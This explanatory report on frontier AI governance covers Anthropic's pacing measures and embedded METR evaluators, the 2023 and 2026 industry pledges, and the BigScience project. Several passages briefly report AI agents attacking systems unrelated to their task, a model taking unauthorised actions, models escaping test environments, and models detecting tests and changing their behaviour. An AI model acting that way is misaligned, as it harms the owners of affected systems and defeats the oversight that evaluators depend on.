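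The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue over how the directors of such a company balance profit and public purpose need 2% of the shares if the company is private, which in Anthropic's case would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Shareholders could use this right whether they think Anthropic is reckless or think it is sacrificing too much profit. Neither group would win easily, because courts usually defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

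The trust has weaker outside backing than the OpenAI Foundation. California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's commitments, but Anthropic gave the power to enforce the trust's terms to itself and to large, long-standing shareholders. If they all agreed to weaken the trust, the public would have no official to appeal to.

### What Anthropic did alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

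He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those governments then seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators, and the other two steps required the agreement of other companies and governments.

In his second essay, eleven weeks later, Amodei announced more action. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided it needed better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was ready to extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also paused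 the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Nearly every measure has a larger counterpart that Amodei thinks should apply to everyone:

| What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei wants from governments or rivals |
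|---|---|
| Let in embedded evaluators | A law requiring them at all frontier developers |
| Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen |
| Paused general release of new frontier models | Compulsory testing, and a government power to block releases and internal use |
| Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Shared limits on the pace of progress, and coordination with China |

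Anthropic had delayed work before November. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late August the company disclosed it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions. That pause followed an embarrassment, but Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the November delay. If so, the November delay is better evidence of self-restraint than most of what companies did that summer.

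Not everyone believes the pause was a sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. An employee might plausibly expose an outright lie, but would be less likely to expose a delay that was partly convenient. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they saw the company's earlier training schedule.

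Checking the 14-day wait would take more work, since someone has to know when a model was finished and what people did with it next. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The wait starts when the auditor receives the hash, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as fighting a harmful model that was already loose. The hash prevents the developer from later swapping in a different model, but the auditor would still need to see which models the developer's researchers were using.

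Investors did not seem to mind the restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's price is weak evidence, and shareholders may have judged that the measures would cost little.

### How much time this buys

Some AI safety researchers agree with that judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the measures into its computer model of how AI might automate its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

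The group simulates a feedback loop in which researchers, computing power and existing AI systems produce better AI, which then does more of the research. Because nobody knows how strong the loop is, the group runs the simulation many times with different assumptions and takes the middle result. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

Delaying a training run by six weeks sets progress back only a few days because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have. If the next model would make research 6% faster (an invented figure), getting it 42 days late would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The real simulation is far more complicated, but this is the basic reason that delaying one training run has so little effect.

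The 14-day wait does more, because it would apply to every important model and researchers would always be working with slightly old tools. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same model as Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126.

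Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On these estimates, even the wait he wants the law to require would add only about four months. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide ranges of results. But the model would have to be badly wrong for Anthropic's own measures to add a year.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Amodei is talking about how much of its lead Anthropic risks losing, while Lifland is talking about how much longer the world has to prepare. A company acting alone can give up much of its lead while giving the world very little extra time.

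The forecasters' model measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how well prepared Anthropic is when they do. If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to make its weights much harder to steal, the added security would be worth having even if those capabilities arrived on the same day as before.

### What the evaluators have seen

Embedding evaluators is the measure that has progressed furthest so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

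The six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

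These terms are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published the same month. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the review.

The first large study with deep access, by METR, appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding some fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

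METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models in its main calculation, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

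Readers cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

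That reason is respectable, because details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same and so feed the race the evaluators are monitoring. But a company would also give that reason to protect its trade secrets. The public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence the public can't see. People living near a nuclear plant have to trust INPO in much the same way, but a federal regulator also inspects the plant, and none inspects Anthropic.

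Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't deserve that trust because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. METR also began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder was one of Anthropic's first trustees.

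The charge about authority is correct, and two and a half full-time people are very few for a company that has hired thousands. The charge about independence is less convincing in practice, because METR has rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports and questioned whether another was right about a threshold, and a captured evaluator would probably have been less critical. But METR may find it harder to stay critical over time, particularly if no other organisation has the same access. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay for them.

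### Does a careful leader slow the race?

Anthropic's strategy depends on the race to the top, and the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy supports both sides of the dispute about that strategy. Anthropic's example helped persuade other developers to write safety frameworks, though they copied the policy's format more readily than its most demanding commitments. Competition from those developers then led Anthropic to drop the toughest part of its own policy.

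Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and each advance put more pressure on other companies to hurry. Some observers also suspect its motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had called for a slowdown in June, days after reportedly filing to sell its shares. The timing is awkward, but it doesn't show that the call was insincere, and Amodei had been working on AI risks long before Anthropic existed.

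Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic should stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days each time would delay it by 84 days. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what their competitors do. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

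Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the technology could do so much good. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, put the case for staying in the race into numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads, and 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But this leaves out the "raise awareness" half of SURA. Suppose there is also a probability *q* that Anthropic's stopping would shock governments and rivals into a general slowdown, with a 95% chance of going well. Stopping is now the better choice if

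0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

which means that *q* must be above about 57%. That seems a lot to expect from one company's gesture. But if Anthropic's leadership raises the chance of success only from 60% to 70%, *q* has to be only about 29%.

The dispute therefore depends on how much safer the world is with Anthropic in front, and on how others would respond if it dropped out. Amodei has a strong interest in the answer to the first question being "much safer", which is a reason to discount his opinion, though not to dismiss it. The second question is harder to answer. None of the developers stopped when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023, but no leading company had stopped first, so the episode doesn't show how the others would respond if one did.

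Lifland takes a position between the two. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails, he wants it to resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so no arrangement among American companies could be enough.

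Many people inside the companies also doubt that one developer can slow the race alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". When Amodei made his own appeal in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier for a rival than joining one.

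## Industry pledges, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's safety policy each bound a single company. Since 2023 the leading developers have also made promises together, usually because a government asked them to. Researchers have checked one set of these promises closely, and their findings help in judging the newest set, the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

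### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In May 2023, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That July the four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight promises, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on climate change. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* described the promises as "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

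The July promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The seven companies therefore promised almost nothing about the products they were selling when they signed. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. This was sensible because, under the old wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the promises didn't cover.

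The White House did not arrange for anyone to check whether companies kept their commitments, and companies that broke them faced no penalty. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said at the time that "voluntary commitments are not enough when it comes to Big Tech", as Common Dreams reported. Trump later repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments that Biden's administration had asked for.

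Also in July 2023, the four companies that had met Biden in May founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum lets its members share information about risks and publishes technical reports on how to put a safety framework into practice. The reports explain what a good framework needs but don't grade the companies that have one.

The Seoul commitments, signed by sixteen companies at an international AI summit in May 2024, went further than the White House ones. The signatories came from more countries and included Zhipu AI from China, Samsung from South Korea and Mistral from France. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep severe risks below limits it had set in advance.

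But each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether a model exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with published frameworks in late 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen had missed the deadline by months. Most of the twelve wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, a much weaker commitment than the signatories had made in Seoul.

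### How well companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. They then looked for evidence that each of the sixteen companies satisfied each indicator, making 480 judgements in all. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. If they could not find enough, the company got a zero for that indicator.

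| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain some of its low score. But the eight companies that signed in September 2023 had more than 15 months and averaged 45%, compared with 69% for the original seven.

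The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. This doesn't show that joining the forum makes a company keep its promises, because the members are mostly very large developers with plenty of staff to write public reports, and some of their points came from sharing information through the forum. Those points explain only part of the gap, since information sharing accounted for four of the 30 indicators.

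The differences between promises were even larger than the differences between companies:

| Promise | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using both staff and outsiders | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk that the promise listed |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
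| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% on average, with eleven companies on zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, with eight companies on zero |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% on average, though half the companies made no models of this kind |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | Every company reported its models' abilities |
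| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Work on society's greatest challenges and teach people about AI | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |

Companies did well on commitments that served their interests. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helped promote the models. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators but lost points for not reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

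Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, perhaps partly because of the scoring method. Describing defences in detail could help a thief, and some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three security indicators from published material, so the others could probably have disclosed something too. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to publicise the reward.

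A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. High scores can mislead too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Some promises, such as the one about "advancing privacy", were so vague that any score was debatable.

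The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. It has no scores from before 2023 and no similar companies that refused to sign, whereas economists studying Responsible Care could compare members with non-members. A company may have earned most of its points for practices it already had. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges spell out what would count as keeping them, fit each promise to the type of company making it, and require a public report after, say, six months.

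### Would more disclosure be enough?

A paper from April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a reason to doubt that public reports would solve the problem. It compares six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, against six standards that political theorists have set for legitimate authority:

- **Legitimacy:** people who must live with a decision get reasons they could reasonably accept.
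- **Accountability:** an independent body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** someone outside has the authority to correct or stop the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** the people affected can challenge and overturn decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** the lowest level that can handle a decision gets to make it.
- **Institutional resilience:** the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

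The paper rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each standard. For example, the US medical device regulator gets "strong" for accountability because it can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it. Voluntary commitments have the weakest design of the six, but the paper includes them because in practice they govern the most capable models.

The 2023 promises fell short of the accountability standard. Wang and colleagues could see some of what the companies had done, but they could not make a company explain a score of zero, and no one could punish a company for receiving one.

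The paper's more unusual argument is that reports of the kind Wang and colleagues want are necessary but not sufficient, because someone also has to find out whether the tests can be trusted. If a company publishes the workings of a simple sentencing tool, a statistician can check them. But recent AI models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a developer could publish all its test results in good faith and still mislead the public.

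One person assigned all 36 ratings, and the paper offers its findings only as hypotheses. It also can't separate two explanations for why oversight is weakest where AI is most capable. The models may be too advanced for anyone to oversee well, or the companies may have designed weak commitments. The second explanation is more encouraging, because governments could replace weak commitments with stronger rules.

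### From a call to slow down to an accord

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of AI's threat to humanity, and several industry leaders began calling for a slowdown.

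Most of them did so on a single Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. in Washington, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. An hour later, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct, though "the details need working through".

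The most important missing detail was a definition of "slow." Altman was more specific about oversight. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

The companies also had political reasons to speak up. Congressional elections were 51 days away, lawmakers were pressing the speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The biologists at Asilomar had a similar motive but their restraint was real, so the timing doesn't prove the AI executives were insincere.

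David Sacks, Trump's adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal for government help was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. The challenge was fair to companies that said the danger was urgent, but Sacks ignored the reason they gave for wanting help, which was that a company slowing down alone could fall behind.

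Seventeen days later, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 promises, did not sign the accord.

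### The four layers

The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes four layers of controls and audits that each company should have. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) includes most of the text.

The bottom layer is internal controls. A company should monitor what its models can do and how well they behave, paying particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure, during training as well as after release, that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. The 2023 safety promises had focused on testing products before the public got them, but the summer's incidents showed that a model could do harm before release.

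An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether any problems have been fixed. Such a team would be new for some developers, judging by the low scores for internal audit in the study of safety frameworks.

An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. This has the same weakness as the audits in Responsible Care, because the company decides what counts as "intended". A developer could still pass if its controls let an engineer ignore an alert that a model is trying to reach the internet.

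The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and it must make sure the company deals with what they find. The accord does not require anyone to send these reports to the government, the other companies or the public. If an auditor found something alarming and the committee did nothing, outsiders might never learn of it.

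The accord also set no deadline or penalty. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, objects to the accord's wording in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He found the word "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards.

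Martin is a little too harsh. Near the end, the companies also wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it, which is closer to a promise. But his main point is right. By law, the agreements he used to negotiate had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, but the accord gives no one outside a company the means to enforce anything.

The accord is less detailed than the 2023 promises. Its four layers do not mention rewarding outsiders who report flaws or protecting model weights, the 2023 promise that companies had the least to show for. But the accord gives three separate groups the job of checking what companies do, a job the 2023 signatories gave to no one. If the auditors are good and the directors listen to them, this checking could matter more than a longer list of promises.

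### Defenders and critics

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg defended the accord by pointing to the several layers of auditing and stressing the need to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended. The public would have more reason for that confidence if it could read the audits.

Sacks, who had dared the companies to slow down on their own, praised them for accepting responsibility, though they had not slowed down. Amodei called the accord only a start. He told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber and colleagues note.

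Londono (2026) gives the accord qualified support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation. Londono sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics mostly object to who is in charge. Before the accord existed, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself." Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord does let each company decide which controls to have, how strict to make them and whom to hire to examine them.

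Lina Khan went further and dismissed self-regulation by big technology companies as "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The evidence on AI companies is less one-sided. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of what companies had promised in 2023. That is a poor result for promises made to the president about public safety, though the leading developers did considerably better.

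Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord provides none of these. Its defenders could answer that it doesn't prevent them and that the companies acknowledged in the text that laws might follow.

### What the signatories have done since

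At the signing, Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In December, officials from his AI task force met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX took part as the owner of xAI.

At the meeting, the companies set the accord's first deadlines. They agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives January 31 as the deadline for minimum oversight standards.

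The deadlines are a real improvement, because anyone can now see whether a company has missed one. But hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards, which is an odd order. An auditor who starts in December may help write demanding standards, or may have to accept whatever the client decides in January.

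Some companies have done more than this, but little of it is clearly due to the accord. Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, and it later decided to delay training, which went beyond anything in the accord. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing. Martin cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing safety with each other by mid-September.

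### Why it is hard to slow down together

On September 12 the heads of the main American developers endorsed slower development. The accord they signed on September 29 calls for building AI more carefully, but not more slowly. There were several obstacles to agreeing on a slowdown.

Competition law restricts what AI companies can agree to do together. When rivals agree to limit what they produce, courts usually treat the agreement as a cartel, because customers end up with fewer or worse products. AI companies that agreed to release new models less often could be accused of forming a cartel even if their motive was safety. They run much less risk by sharing a method for testing models, since this doesn't limit what any of them sells. Amodei therefore wants the government to waive antitrust rules for work on safety.

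Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that federal officials would not enforce antitrust law against the companies, at least when they meet to set standards. That would be a weak basis for an agreement to slow down, because state attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases, and a later administration could take a different view. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This is true of work inside one company, but it doesn't help with limits that are useful only if every company accepts them.

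Investors are another obstacle. Martin distinguishes whether companies should slow down from whether they will. A company has limited money, staff and computing power, and moving some of these to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable. Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, while revenue grew by more than 1,000% to $4.6 billion. Investors accept losses on that scale because they expect the growth to continue.

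Anthropic has committed huge sums to computing infrastructure, and a developer with such commitments has to pay them even if it pauses training. Larger commitments therefore make a pause harder to afford. Investors' reactions could change, however. Their first reaction to Anthropic's delay in November was mild, and a serious accident might persuade them that caution is cheaper.

Competition with China limits how much even a united American industry would slow down. Amodei wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. If American developers were six months ahead, they could spend up to six months on safety before Chinese developers overtook them. Nobody knows the exact size of the lead, so cautious governments would want to use only part of it.

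A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. Amodei set out several possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Measuring how fast another country's AI is improving itself would be much more difficult than counting missiles, though.

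The two governments have not moved far in this direction. A few days before the accord, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But on the day of the signing, Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading." Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how China, meanwhile, has been building its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

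The White House's opposition to a slowdown makes the other obstacles harder to remove. Only the federal government can negotiate with China, and the companies need its help to get a secure exemption from competition law. Yet Trump ruled out federal restrictions on AI on the day of the signing. The companies can agree on better controls with his approval, but agreeing to slow down would mean defying him.

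## BigScience and open communities that build models together

BigScience was a research project that ran from May 2021 to July 2022, in which volunteers from around the world built a large language model called BLOOM and gave it away. Unlike the companies that signed the White House accord, it had no owners or executives to make the final decisions. The volunteers wrote an ethical charter for themselves and a licence for everyone who used the model.

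### Who took part and who decided

The BigScience project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and managers at GENCI and IDRIS, the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the talks quickly settled on training a language model with roughly 100 billion parameters. Most models of that size belonged to companies that trained them in private.

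More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience. Akiki and colleagues, who took part themselves, could identify 365 people who contributed directly to the released work. Participants, most of them unpaid, split into 30 working groups on subjects from model design to law, and the groups' chairs held a call every two weeks. Before going ahead with a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise.

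Consensus takes time, and the project had deadlines. When the volunteers struggled to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Two of its employees also managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help. Hugging Face therefore had a good deal of influence, even though the rules gave it no final say. In a survey at the end of the project, most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, but only 24 people replied.

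### The charter and the training data

In its ethical charter, BigScience committed itself to inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Members had a right to object to any of these values. The organisers adopted the latest version by questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for long discussions but left less room for nuance. The charter set no penalties. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) accept that a charter is hard to enforce by itself and needs something more binding alongside it, such as a licence.

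The charter did influence how the volunteers chose BLOOM's training data, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam and other junk in each language. This gave people who knew the local conditions real control over what the model learned from, as Ostrom's principles recommend.

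The volunteers asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text. They published only 223 of the 498 datasets, because licences, privacy risks or agreements with the suppliers ruled out sharing the rest.

They had planned something more ambitious. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes an international network in which local hosts would hold data under agreements with the suppliers. Anyone who found their private information in a dataset could ask the host to remove it. AI developers would not be allowed to pass the data on, and might have to fetch a fresh copy at set intervals so that deleted material did not survive in old copies. A central organisation would bring the parties together, with help from lawyers and advocacy groups.

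BigScience could not fully set up this network before training began. It also took 38% of its text from a general crawl of the web, partly because the volunteers' own selection was too small for a model of BLOOM's size. Nobody could ask everyone who wrote those pages for permission. The project worked hard to include African languages, but Niger-Congo languages such as Swahili and Yoruba made up only about one part in 4,000 of the text.

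Much of this depended on who controlled the computing time. A community that borrows its computers has to work to the lender's timetable, even if the lender never interferes. BigScience had a French public grant to use the Jean Zay supercomputer for a limited period, with no claim on it afterwards. Ideally the volunteers would have settled how to govern the data before collecting it, but the training date forced them to do much of both at the same time. Akiki and colleagues had wanted to avoid the industry's habit of "train first, ask questions later", and they partly succeeded.

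### A licence with forbidden uses

BLOOM's licence is one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). It lets anyone use, alter and share the model free of charge, but bans 13 types of use. These include harassing or impersonating people, giving medical advice, predicting who will commit a crime, and publishing machine-written text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

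Suppose a software firm turns BLOOM into a health chatbot, and a clinic runs it on its own computers to advise patients. The licence forbids this, but BigScience has no inspectors and can't see what the clinic is running. A patient who got bad advice might complain, but would first have to find out that the chatbot was built on BLOOM.

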